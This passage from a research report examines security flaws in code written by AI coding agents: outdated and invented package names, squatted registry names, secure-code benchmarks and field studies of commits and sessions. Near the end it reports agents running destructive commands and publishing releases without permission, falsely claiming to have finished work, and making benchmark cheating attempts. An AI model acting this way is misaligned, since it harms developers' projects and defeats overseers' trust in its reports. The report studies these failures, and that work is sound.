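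Neither team reports how many of the added packages did not exist. For each package that an agent or a person added or updated, Singla and colleagues checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was opened.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known flaw | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
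| Of these, a safe version was available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, the fix needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |

A major upgrade, such as from version 1 to version 2, may change how the package works, so the developer may have to rewrite code that uses it. The agents' choices were therefore harder to repair, as well as vulnerable more often. However, a smaller share of the flaws they introduced were critical, 12.0% compared with 23.3% for people. A flaw in a package also does not always make the project vulnerable, because the project may never use the affected part.

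The comparison is reversed if we count per pull request. People introduced their 659 vulnerable versions in only 6,618 pull requests, or about ten per 100, while the agents introduced fewer than three per 100. The average human pull request changed nearly ten dependencies and the average agent pull request fewer than two, so the people were apparently doing different work, perhaps including large batches of routine updates. The main purpose of such updates is to choose an up-to-date version, which could explain people's lower rate per package. It would also fit the finding that people removed 1,975 vulnerable versions, three times as many as they introduced, whereas agents removed 826 and introduced 924. Singla and colleagues caution that they do not know whether agents and people had similar tasks.

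### Version numbers from memory

The large share of major upgrades suggests that the agents used version numbers remembered from their training data. By the time a model writes code, some of those versions are at least one major release behind.

In October 2026, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether newer agents choose outdated package versions. They wrote 60 tasks that called for a popular package without naming it, and ran each task three times. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 used the expected package in 146 runs and chose an outdated version in 42 of them (29%). OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used the expected package in 139 runs and chose an outdated version in 54 of them (39%).

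Most of these cases came from GitHub Actions, a system for automating tasks such as running a project's tests. It has no install command, so the agent has to type the version number, and both agents typed an outdated one every time. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Claude Code and 22% for OpenCode. In the 61 runs with packages from npm and PyPI, neither agent chose an outdated version. They usually ran a command that fetches the latest release, and in a few cases wrote a version range that allows it.

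An outdated version isn't always vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues counted any choice that ruled out the latest release as outdated, including some deliberate ones, as when a newer release would not run on the installed version of a programming language. The newest release can also be more dangerous if an attacker has just taken over the package, so some teams wait a few days before updating. Even so, the test gives some reason to think that the 2.5% figure from the 2025 pull requests is out of date for Python and JavaScript. The harness can also correct many of the model's errors about package versions. When Sharma and colleagues added a check that rejected outdated or nonexistent packages and named the current version, the agents corrected their choices in 39 of the 42 runs with outdated versions using Claude and 52 of 54 using DeepSeek.

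### The react-codeshift case

The best-documented case of an invented package in real projects began on 17 October 2025, when a developer added 47 AI-written skills (instruction files for agents) to a public project. At least two of them included instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. Its name looks like a blend of two real tools' names, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

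Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that other developers then copied the project. One of them put the skill into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name with an empty package to keep attackers from taking it, 237 repositories contained the command. All of them trace back to the same commit, so they should be counted as one hallucination. The name was now part of the skill's instructions, so it could spread without any model repeating the mistake.

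The command in the skills uses npx, a tool that downloads a package and runs it in one step. The empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because security scanners and services that copy the registry download every new package. Over the next five days it had four, one, three, one and three. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skill, since downloads of a package that nobody uses normally drop to zero. This is plausible, but the figures do not identify who made each request, so the downloads could also have come from people following the instructions.

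In early 2024 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package that did not exist, huggingface-cli, and uploaded an empty package under that name. According to Durnas, it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. In February 2026, a malicious package called unused-imports had 233 downloads a week. Its name is a shortened form of a real package's name, eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and a model could easily confuse the two. But Durnas points out that the downloads might also come from old documentation or from other packages that depend on it, and that nobody can prove what the attacker intended.

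These figures show that people or machines request packages under names that models invented. They cannot be turned into a rate, because there is no record of how many installations agents attempted in the same period, and one automated system can download a package many times.

### From an invented name to a malicious install

An invented name leads to an attack only if several things happen in turn. Researchers have measured some of them.

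| Step | Best available measurement |
|---|---|
| A model invents a package name | 2.2–3.4% of answers |
| A person or an agent tries to install it | None |
| Somebody has registered the name by then | 25 of 2,282 names (1.1%) within about six months |
| The registered package is malicious | At least 1 of the 25 |
| Its code runs before the registry removes it | None |

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the second step, installation. No published study seems to have measured how often hallucinated or typosquatted packages are installed in real use. In principle, a researcher could measure this by extracting every install command from agent session logs like those Baumann and colleagues collected, then checking whether each package existed at the time and who had published it.

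The registration figures are from Churilov, who had accidentally published the list of shared names in April 2026. After the mistake was discovered, Churilov used it to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. By November, somebody had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both groups. However, the test was too small to detect a rise from 1% to anything below about 10%.

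Most of the 25 registrations may be harmless. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so the number of malicious packages could be higher. Some may be ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose a plausible name that models also generate. Determining whether attackers are targeting hallucinations would require comparing the 1% registration rate with the rate for similar names that no model has generated.

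Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware. The registries had removed the malware, and npm now holds 13 of the names. The attackers may not have been exploiting hallucinations, since a model could have learned a name from the malicious package or from reports about it. These 23 names are not among the 2,282.

Multiplying the figures in the table does not give the share of answers that name an invented package somebody has registered. If 3% of answers contain an invented name and 1% of distinct invented names get registered, that share could differ from 0.03%, because the first figure is a share of answers, the second is a share of names, and some names appear much more often than others.

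Suppose 300 out of 10,000 answers contain an invented package name, with 100 different names among them. One name appears in 102 answers, and each of the other 99 appears in two. An attacker registers one name, which is 1% of the 100.

| | Answers that name the attacker's package | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplication (3% × 1%) | 3 | 0.03% |
| The attacker registers a rare name | 2 | 0.02% |
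| The attacker registers the common name | 102 | 1.02% |

The correct method is to add up, over all the registered names, the share of answers in which each name appears. Simple multiplication gives the same result only if registered names are on average as common as the rest. Attackers have good reason to prefer common names and can find them for about $1,160 in model fees, Churilov's estimate for a test of this size. Names also vary widely in how often they appear, as the 104 shared names show. Churilov does not report how often the models mentioned the 25 registered names, so the correct sum cannot be calculated from the published figures.

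The timing does not match either. Churilov counts a name as hallucinated only if it was unregistered when the model produced it, so trying to install it then would have failed. The name becomes dangerous only if somebody registers it while the code or instructions containing it are still in use, as with react-codeshift, or if a model produces it again after it has been registered.

By then, however, the package exists, so it no longer counts as a hallucination. In Hillah and colleagues' test, some prompts named two packages that had appeared on PyPI only months earlier. All six models used one of them and four used the other, and the registry check passed every time. Both packages may be legitimate, but the answers would still have counted as correct if an attacker had published them. A hallucination rate therefore leaves out the cases in which installing a package would run an attacker's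 code.

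## Vulnerable code in controlled tests

A model can invent a package name in almost any programming task, but most vulnerabilities are possible only in certain tasks. A function that adds two numbers cannot be open to SQL injection, because it never sends anything to a database. Researchers who test models for vulnerable code therefore choose tasks with an obvious solution that does what the user asked but leaves an opening for an attacker. Models write insecure code in many of these tasks, but their failure rates apply only to tasks of this kind.

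### One task from prompt to verdict

A complete test has a task with a trap, a check that the code works, and a check that the code avoids the trap. The prompt describes what the program should do and usually does not mention security.

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a user's ID from a web form and returns that user's record from a database. One solution pastes the ID into the query text, which then reads "SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = 7". A safer solution sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the ID separately, so the database treats the input as a value and never as part of the command.

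The functional test calls the function with the ID 7 and checks that it returns one record. The security test calls it with "7 OR 1=1". If the function pastes that string into its query, the query selects every user, because 1=1 is always true.

| Solution | Result for "7" | Result for "7 OR 1=1" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes the ID into the query | One record | All records | Works, but vulnerable |
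| Sends the ID separately | One record | No records | Works and is secure |
| Contains a bug and never returns anything | No records | No records | Does not work |

A broken function can also pass the security test, so *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of answers that pass both the functional and security tests as its main measure.

Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and checked the tests before using them. The original vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code had to pass both. They also pasted the repaired lines into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when a program runs. If this version passed the security tests, those tests were matching text instead of checking what the program did.

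One task was to rebuild the part of a Java application that imports uploaded archives. The specification required the program to read each file in the archive as YAML, a common text format for settings, but left the parser settings to the agent. Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model running in Claude Code, read eleven files, wrote 207 lines and tested them with 33 checks of its own, which led it to find and fix a bug with damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the YAML library's default settings, which let an uploaded file determine what types of object the program creates, and an attacker can use this to run code. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe setting and passed all the tests.

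### Early tests of Copilot and its users

In the best-known early test, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios built around dangerous weaknesses from the CWE list. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. Copilot worked alone, so this figure includes flaws that a developer might have noticed and corrected.

Two user studies from 2023 tested people writing code with an assistant and reached different conclusions. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related tasks such as encrypting a text and querying a database. Of these, 33 could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's later coding agent. In the database task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared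 with 7% of those without it. The people with the assistant were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) suggests that people tend to review polished code less thoroughly than their own rough drafts.

In *Lost at C*, Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, some with a Codex-based assistant. The students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The researchers concluded that the assistant added little risk.

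The tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues used problems in which security was the main difficulty, such as choosing an encryption method, and a beginner might accept whatever the assistant proposed. The shopping list task was an ordinary programming exercise, although C makes memory errors easy for anyone. Both studies were also small. Perry's control group had 14 people, so the 7% represents one person.

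Both assistants were far weaker than current models, and their users still wrote or assembled much of the code themselves. Most later tests have no human participants, which better reflects how people use coding agents, because they check the agents' work less closely.

### Veracode's series since 2025

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has repeated the same test since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Python, Java, JavaScript and C#) and four weaknesses. In each task, the model completes a function based on a comment describing what the function should do, and there are both safe and unsafe ways to write it. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analysis tool.

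The four weaknesses are SQL injection, outdated encryption methods, cross-site scripting, and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays text from one visitor without neutralizing it, so a script hidden in the text runs in other visitors' browsers. In log injection, an attacker's input adds false entries to a program's log.

Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that more than 100 models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases in the first round. The average pass rate barely changed for a year, then rose to 62% in October 2026. The table combines the company's headline averages with its rates for each weakness. The weakness rates for 2025 come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, those for July 2026 from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and those for October 2026 from Vonk's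 *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

| Share of answers without the flaw | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated encryption | 85.6% | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Headline average | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

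The headline figure of 62% does not match the four October rates above it, which, as Vonk points out, average only 50.4%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may weight the tasks differently, but the published design has 20 tasks for each weakness, so a simple average should be right. The gap also existed before the October update, when the four rates averaged about 49% in both the spring and July. From July to October, this average rose by about one point, while the headline figure rose by six.

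A more likely explanation is that the two sets of figures cover different models. Vonk found that the 62% is the average score of the 18 models on the October leaderboard. Veracode also reports averages of 55% for large models and 51% for small ones, and it is hard to see how both could be so low if they covered the same 18 models. The rates by weakness may include many older models from earlier rounds. If so, they would understate recent progress. The headline figure can overstate it, because Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, and adding stronger models can raise the average even if no individual model improves.

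The best scores have hardly changed in a year. In autumn 2025, Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced a record 73% on the same 80-task test, shared by Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. One task is worth 1.25 points, so 72% and 73% are practically a tie. Veracode (2026) gave the previous high as 68%, GPT-5.5's leading score in July, but both 2025 scores were higher than that. The improvement since 2025 is mainly that more models now score well.

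Models did far worse in Java than in the other three languages, passing 31% of the Java tasks in October compared with 57–64% in the others. Veracode suspects this is because models learned from large amounts of old Java code written before modern security practices, but it has not tested this.

Veracode's test checks whether the code has correct syntax, but not whether it works. The share of answers with correct syntax rose from about 50% in 2023 to nearly 100%, but a function with perfect syntax can still return the wrong record. The security check has the usual limits of static analysis, and it counts a flaw that lets an attacker forge a log entry the same as one that lets them steal a database. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) acknowledges that the models worked without tools. An agent that can run its code and read the rest of the project might do better or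 worse.

### Tests with whole applications and projects

Newer tests are closer to what agents do, and they run the finished code. *BaxBench* (2025) covers backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, and its security tests attack the finished backend. Even the best of the 11 models tested in early 2025 rarely produced a backend that was both correct and secure.

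Other researchers take their tasks from existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a set of 186 such tasks. The researchers started with more than 20,000 changes in which human developers had repaired a vulnerability. For each suitable case, they went back to the version before the repair, removed the whole feature that contained the flaw, and had an agent write a request for that feature. A different agent then had to rebuild the feature. The average solution is 175 lines long, in a project of about 236,000 lines. Most of the security tests came from the original developers, who added them with the repair. Zhao and colleagues checked the tests by hand and rewrote any that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution.

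*SecureVibeBench* (2025) applies a similar idea to C and C++. Its tasks put an agent in the situation where a human developer first introduced a vulnerability, to test whether the agent makes the same mistake.

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older set of short coding tasks. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for the study but says it had no part in the design or the conclusions.

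Wu and colleagues used the widest range of tasks. For each of 150 vulnerabilities, the agent fills in the affected functions in one task, writes the affected files in another, and rebuilds a larger part of the project in a third. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the fix.

| Study | Agents or models | Code works | Code works and avoids the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet in the harness SWE-agent | 57% | 11.8% |
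| Kabanov, July 2026 | Four models | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Six agents | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |

The rows come from different tasks, so the differences between them do not measure progress. For example, Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score in Wu's test, 25.1%, and its code worked in about 90% of the tasks. But Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports that the same model scored 59.8% for function and 19.0% for security in another test of 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Compagna also found record numbers of timeouts and attempts to cheat, which may explain part of the gap.

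The studies' results are closer on the share of working code that is vulnerable. That share was 79% for the agent in Zhao's study, two-thirds to three-quarters in Kabanov's, and about 72% for Claude Fable 5 in Wu's. A user who accepts code as soon as it works would therefore have accepted the flaw in most of these cases.

The agents in Wu's test did not all fail on the same tasks. At least one of the six produced a working and secure solution in 44% of the tasks, but all six did so in only 4% (19 of 450). Individual models were also inconsistent. Even the best one avoided only about 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three versions of the task. Each agent attempted each task once, so some of this variation may be chance.

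### Why function improved faster than security

In Kabanov's study, models solved 83–95% of tasks correctly, up from 44–61% for an earlier generation, but security improved much less. In one of the two sets of tasks, the model that wrote correct code most often ranked last for security.

Part of the reason is that agents get feedback on whether their code works while they write it. If a query contains a typing error, the database returns an error message and the agent can try again, but a query open to injection runs normally until somebody attacks it. An agent could write and run its own attack, but Kimi-K3's 33 checks on the import program evidently did not include the one that would have exposed the flaw. Wu and colleagues found that secure solutions generally took about as many steps as vulnerable ones, so the agents that avoided a flaw usually did so while writing the code, not in a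 separate round of checking.

Training may have the same bias. Veracode argues that AI companies reward models for code that passes functional tests, which the safe and unsafe versions of a function usually both pass. Wu and colleagues suspect the same cause. This is plausible, but neither team compared models trained with and without rewards for security. *SecureVibe* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that secure solutions depend on planning, coding and testing for security, and describes a training method that made an agent do all three more often.

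Veracode also blames training data. Its example is SQL injection. Public code contains thousands of queries with pasted-in text, and models may repeat the most common patterns. But SQL injection is one of the two weaknesses that models usually avoid. Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) suggests that newer training data may contain fewer such flaws. Vonk similarly attributes the small improvement on cross-site scripting to training data that includes more code using modern web frameworks, which neutralize text by default.

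Another of Veracode's explanations is that models recognize local patterns but cannot follow data through a large program. To prevent log injection, for example, a programmer may have to trace a visitor's input through several functions and a database to the log. This limitation could matter in real projects, but it is a less convincing explanation for Veracode's own results, because each of its tasks involves completing a single function. Wu and colleagues also found that security did not decline when agents had to write more of a project, although the code worked less often. They suggest that an agent with more freedom chooses its own checks, whereas one that fills a gap tends to follow the structure of the vulnerable code around it.

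The type of flaw made a larger difference in their test. The figures below combine all six agents.

| Type of flaw | Tasks with working and secure code |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Unsafe handling of file paths | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Requests to forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

Preventing a memory error often takes a check next to the line that uses the memory, which careful programmers include anyway. But to avoid exposing private information, the agent has to decide which data an answer may contain, without guidance from the specification. It also has to decide, again without guidance, which web addresses a program may fetch for its users. Unless the program refuses addresses inside the company's network, an attacker can use it to reach systems closed to outsiders. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents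 produce secure code mainly as a by-product of good programming, without considering how someone might attack the program.

Lack of security knowledge explains only some of the vulnerable code. In Kabanov's study, models could often name the right defence when asked directly. In several cases a model described the defence in its planning notes but still wrote the vulnerable version. A one-sentence reminder about security also clearly improved the results of three of the four agents that Wu and colleagues retested, though most of their solutions still failed.

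Some of the apparent gap comes from how researchers measure it. Veracode compares correct syntax, which is now almost universal, with the absence of a security flaw, a much harder standard. Researchers also choose the tasks for their security problems, not for how hard it is to make the code work. A set of tasks with hard algorithms and simple security requirements could produce the opposite pattern.

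### Why these rates are not base rates

A base rate would be the share of ordinary coding tasks in which an agent introduces a vulnerability. None of these tests can provide it, because none draws its tasks at random from the work that people give to agents. Suppose an agent introduces a flaw in 70% of tasks with a trap and never in other tasks. Its overall rate then depends on how common traps are:

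| Share of ordinary tasks with a trap | Flawed tasks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 14 |
| 10% | 70 |
| 50% | 350 |

The choice of which weaknesses to test affects the overall pass rate just as much. In Veracode's October figures, the pass rate averages about 86% for SQL injection and encryption but only 15% for cross-site scripting and log injection. Veracode could have reported almost any average between those two figures by choosing a different mix of the same four weaknesses.

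Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. For the tasks based on public vulnerabilities, they favoured large projects and flaws that had taken many lines and files to repair. They then selected the final tasks partly by the severity of the weakness. Hard tasks make it easier to tell strong agents apart, but the failure rate is probably higher than it would be on typical tasks.

Some claims about these tests go further than the results support. Veracode's spring update says that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities" when the prompt gives no security guidance. The test does not support this, because it covers only functions that can be written either safely or unsafely. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode, made a narrower claim in July, that models fail on nearly half of the tasks "where security is needed". The AI Downside repeats the broader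 claim and also attributes a rate of 40–45% to Pearce's and Perry's studies. Pearce's 40% also comes from scenarios chosen for risk, and Perry and colleagues compared people with and without an assistant.

Zhao and colleagues claim only that their tasks are "representative of the security pitfalls that naturally arise in practice", since every flaw was a real developer's mistake. This is a good reason to prefer their tasks to invented ones, but it does not establish how often each kind of mistake occurs. The set includes a feature only if somebody wrote it with a flaw, somebody else noticed, and the developers added a test with the repair. It therefore omits features that were written safely the first time and flaws that nobody has found. Wu and colleagues use their results mainly to argue that agents' code needs careful review before deployment, which does not require a base rate.

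The tests can also miss flaws other than the planned trap. Even a low failure rate per task can leave many applications vulnerable. If an agent avoids each trap 80% of the time and a booking site contains five independent traps, the agent has about a 33% chance of avoiding all five.

Even comparisons between agents depend on which tasks a test includes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had nearly equal scores in Wu's test, 25.1% and 24.7%. But Fable produced working and secure code in 34% of the Java tasks and 9% of the PHP tasks, compared with 16% and 20% for GPT-5.6-Sol. A different balance of Java and PHP tasks could have given either agent a clear lead.

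The agent's 11.8% success rate on SusVibes does not show whether agents are more or less careful than people. Every task exists because a human developer introduced the flaw, so the original developers' success rate is zero by design. To compare agents with people, researchers would have to give the same tasks to other developers who had not seen the repair, or choose tasks without knowing whether anyone had failed them.

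## Vulnerable code in real commits and coding sessions

Field studies can measure how often AI tools introduce security flaws in ordinary work, because tasks in real projects aren't chosen for their security risks. But researchers first have to work out which code an AI tool wrote and whether each flaw was already there.

### Early searches for labelled code

The first field studies looked for code that developers had labelled as AI-written. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Yujia Fu and colleagues collected snippets attributed to Copilot in GitHub projects and scanned them with static analysis tools. These snippets were closer to real practice than answers to test prompts because developers had already chosen to use them.

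Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, did the same on a larger scale. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". After removing duplicates, text files and code in other languages from the 82,413 results, they had 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, reported at least one CWE weakness in 861 (12.1%) of the 7,117 files where the phrase was in a comment. The rate was 16–19% for Python and about 9% for JavaScript. More than 90% of the files came from ChatGPT, so the figure mostly describes code that people copied from a chatbot in 2023 and early 2024.

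Schreiber and Tippe scanned each file once and treated everything below the comment as AI-written. The first flaw was a median of 43 lines below the comment, and in some files a person may have written that part. Some of the weaknesses, such as failing to release a resource after use, also have little to do with attackers.

### Comparing the code before and after a commit

Newer studies examine individual changes instead of whole files. Liu and colleagues searched GitHub's public event records from January 2024 to March 2026 for attribution markers and found 587,118 candidate projects. Only 12,770 of these had at least 100 stars (bookmarks from other users). After further filtering, 302,579 marked commits from 6,299 projects remained, all by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin.

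They then took the following steps for each commit:

1. They retrieved two versions of every changed file, one from just before the commit and one from just after it. They left out tests, documentation and configuration files.
2. They ran Semgrep on both versions to look for security issues, and other tools to look for bugs and untidy code.
3. They matched the findings that appeared in both versions, using the rule, the message and the approximate line number.
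4. They counted an unmatched finding in the new version as introduced, but only if it was on a line that the commit had changed. They counted an unmatched finding in the old version as fixed.
5. They looked for each introduced finding in the project's latest version, to see whether it was still there.

Suppose a file has a risky command on line 40, and an agent inserts three lines near the top. One of them, line 10, pastes a user's input into a database query. Semgrep now reports line 10 and line 43. Comparing line numbers alone would count two new findings and one fixed. Matching shows that line 43 is the old command, so only the query counts as new.

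Liu and colleagues also picked 100 of the marked commits to check by hand. One was no longer available, and they confirmed that the AI tool was involved in the other 99, though a person may have written part of the code.

### Security findings in 302,579 commits

Liu and colleagues found 22,687 new security issues in 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of all the commits. The affected commits contained 4.4 issues on average and were spread across 1,643 projects, or 26% of all the projects.

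Two rules produced 59% of these findings. The most common, with 8,677 findings, flags JavaScript code that builds a file path from a variable. This is harmless if the program sets the variable itself, but visitors who control it may be able to reach files outside the intended folder, an attack known as path traversal. The other, with 4,792 findings, flags text templates into which an attacker might insert formatting codes. Semgrep reported far fewer cases of the more serious patterns, such as code that starts another program (607) and unprocessed database queries (591).

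The researchers judged 85 of 99 sampled findings to be real issues, a precision of 85.9%. But they sampled from all 484,366 issues, only 4.7% of which concerned security. A random sample of 99 would include about five security findings, too few to estimate the false alarm rate for security. They also counted risky patterns that nobody could exploit yet, like the hysteria2 call, as real issues. The share of commits with an exploitable flaw of the kinds Semgrep detects is therefore probably well below 1.7%. Semgrep doesn't detect some flaws, especially missing access checks, so the share with any exploitable flaw could be higher.

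Security issues per 100 commits ranged from 4.3 for Devin to 10.3 for Claude, with Copilot at 4.5 and Cursor at 9.0. Liu and colleagues warn that these differences may reflect how people use the tools. They also did not adjust for commit size.

Of the issues the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. This figure covers every kind of issue, and 89% of them were untidy code. An issue counted as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the file, even if nobody had noticed the problem. Age made little difference, and 21.3% of issues less than three months old were still there, compared with 22.8% of those older than nine months. Most issues that disappear therefore seem to do so early, perhaps because developers are still reworking the new code, and the rest tend to stay.

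### Flaws added and flaws removed

The marked commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed, but they fixed slightly more untidy code than they added. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents are good at simple, repetitive cleanup but worse at problems that require understanding how a program behaves. However, a ratio above one is not surprising in itself, because growing projects add more code than they remove. The study can't show that agents are worse than people, because the researchers chose not to use a human comparison group.

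*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) measured only the net change in the number of security findings. It covered 4,762 pull requests that agents opened on popular Python projects and that developers accepted or rejected without a single comment. Codex opened 4,557 of them, and developers merged 95.7% of those. For each pull request, Hasan and colleagues scanned the whole project before and after the change. The number of security findings stayed the same in 98.53% of cases and changed in only about 70.

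Some of the 98.5% of pull requests may still have introduced new flaws, because the total stays the same if an agent removes one flaw and adds another. For example, 9.8% of Cursor's accepted pull requests introduced a certain weakness, and 9.8% fixed the same weakness. Hasan and colleagues found matching percentages for most of the agents, checked them by hand and concluded that they were probably a coincidence. A more likely explanation is that much of the risky code had only moved, so the comparison counted the same finding once as fixed and once as new.

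Moved code also complicates the counts in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), which examined 322 merged pull requests in which agents reorganized existing code. The Python scanner Bandit reported security findings in 49 of them. All 49 removed at least one old finding, but 27 also added at least one new one. Some of the apparent improvements came from moving the code elsewhere or suppressing the warning. Counts of introduced and fixed flaws can therefore both be too high, and a net count can miss a real new flaw if an unrelated one was fixed.

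### Findings in logged sessions

The logging tool used for the SWE-chat dataset records which lines the agent wrote, which is more precise than a marker for the whole commit. Baumann and colleagues scanned the code before and after each commit with Semgrep's default rules and classified the commits as vibe-coded, human-only or collaborative.

They published a first version in April 2026 and a second with data up to September.

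| New security findings per 1,000 lines | April version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe-coded | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Collaborative | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Human-only | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Vibe-coded compared with human-only | about 9 times | about 4 times |

The newer data has one new finding for about every 2,100 vibe-coded lines and every 8,300 human-written lines. The difference is large, but it has more than halved since April. Better models may explain part of that change, but the mix of projects must have mattered too, because the rate for human-only code rose by half over the same period.

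According to an appendix, the dataset grew from 205 to 707 projects, the number of sessions more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The April figure for vibe coding must also have come from no more than about 6% of the lines, since the average for all commits was only 0.11 at the time. A few unusual projects could have raised that figure considerably.

The kind of work may explain part of the remaining gap. A single Semgrep rule accounts for 33% of all the new findings. It flags projects that use GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation system, to run somebody else's script and refer to that script by a version label. The script's owner can later attach the label to different code, so an attacker who takes over the owner's account can get the project to run the attacker's script. Referring to one exact, unchangeable version is safer, though many careful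 developers use labels. People who vibe-code may set up new projects more often, and so write more GitHub Actions workflow files. The published breakdown by rule does not separate the three groups, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Developers in the human-only group also had an agent open, perhaps to explain the code or find a bug, but they wrote the committed lines themselves. The two groups are therefore more alike than AI users and non-users would be. But developers choose which tasks to hand over completely, and those tasks may differ from the ones they do themselves.

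The April version also gives how many findings each group fixed. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.76 findings per 1,000 lines and fixed 0.52, or about 1.5 introduced for each one fixed, the same ratio as in Liu and colleagues' data. Human-only commits introduced 0.08 and fixed 0.04, a ratio of about two. Vibe coding therefore added more flaws per line, but the ratio of 1.5 is not evidence that agents are worse than people at fixing the flaws they introduce.

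### How much the users catch

People filter agents' work before it reaches a commit. In these sessions, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits, up from 44.3% in the April version. Users deleted about 30% of it, and the agents rewrote most of the rest. Users also pushed back in about half of all turns, interrupting the agent in 4.5% and objecting to its work afterwards in another 45.7%.

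There is no sign that this filter works particularly well for security. Baumann and colleagues classify objections as corrections, rejections or reports that something doesn't work. A vulnerable program usually works, so it may not prompt a report of that last kind. Users kept more of the code when vibe coding (65.0%) than when collaborating (55.9%), perhaps because the agents understood the vibe coding tasks better or because the users looked less closely.

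Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied these objections in 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from the first months of SWE-chat. A language model picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, then discarded those without clear evidence in the conversation, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

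None of the categories is specifically about security. The closest is the violation of an explicit instruction, which occurred in 38% of the episodes. Most of these cases were harmless, such as an agent that kept asking for confirmation after the user had told it to stop. But some agents ran destructive commands without permission. In one session, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the user database's settings, which deleted the existing accounts, and then prepared another change that would have deleted them again.

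Tang and colleagues rated the damage as hard to reverse in only 11 episodes (0.07%). In most of these, an agent exceeded its authority, for example by publishing a release without approval or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The count includes only accidents that developers noticed during the session. If an agent writes a query open to injection and the developer doesn't complain, the flaw never appears in the data, so the low figure is not evidence that agents rarely write vulnerable code.

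In 23% of the episodes, the agent gave a false account of its own work, usually by claiming to have finished something it had not. Episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports and violated instructions made up a growing share of them. Developers may therefore have to check an agent's claim that it has added a security check.

### Agents compared with people

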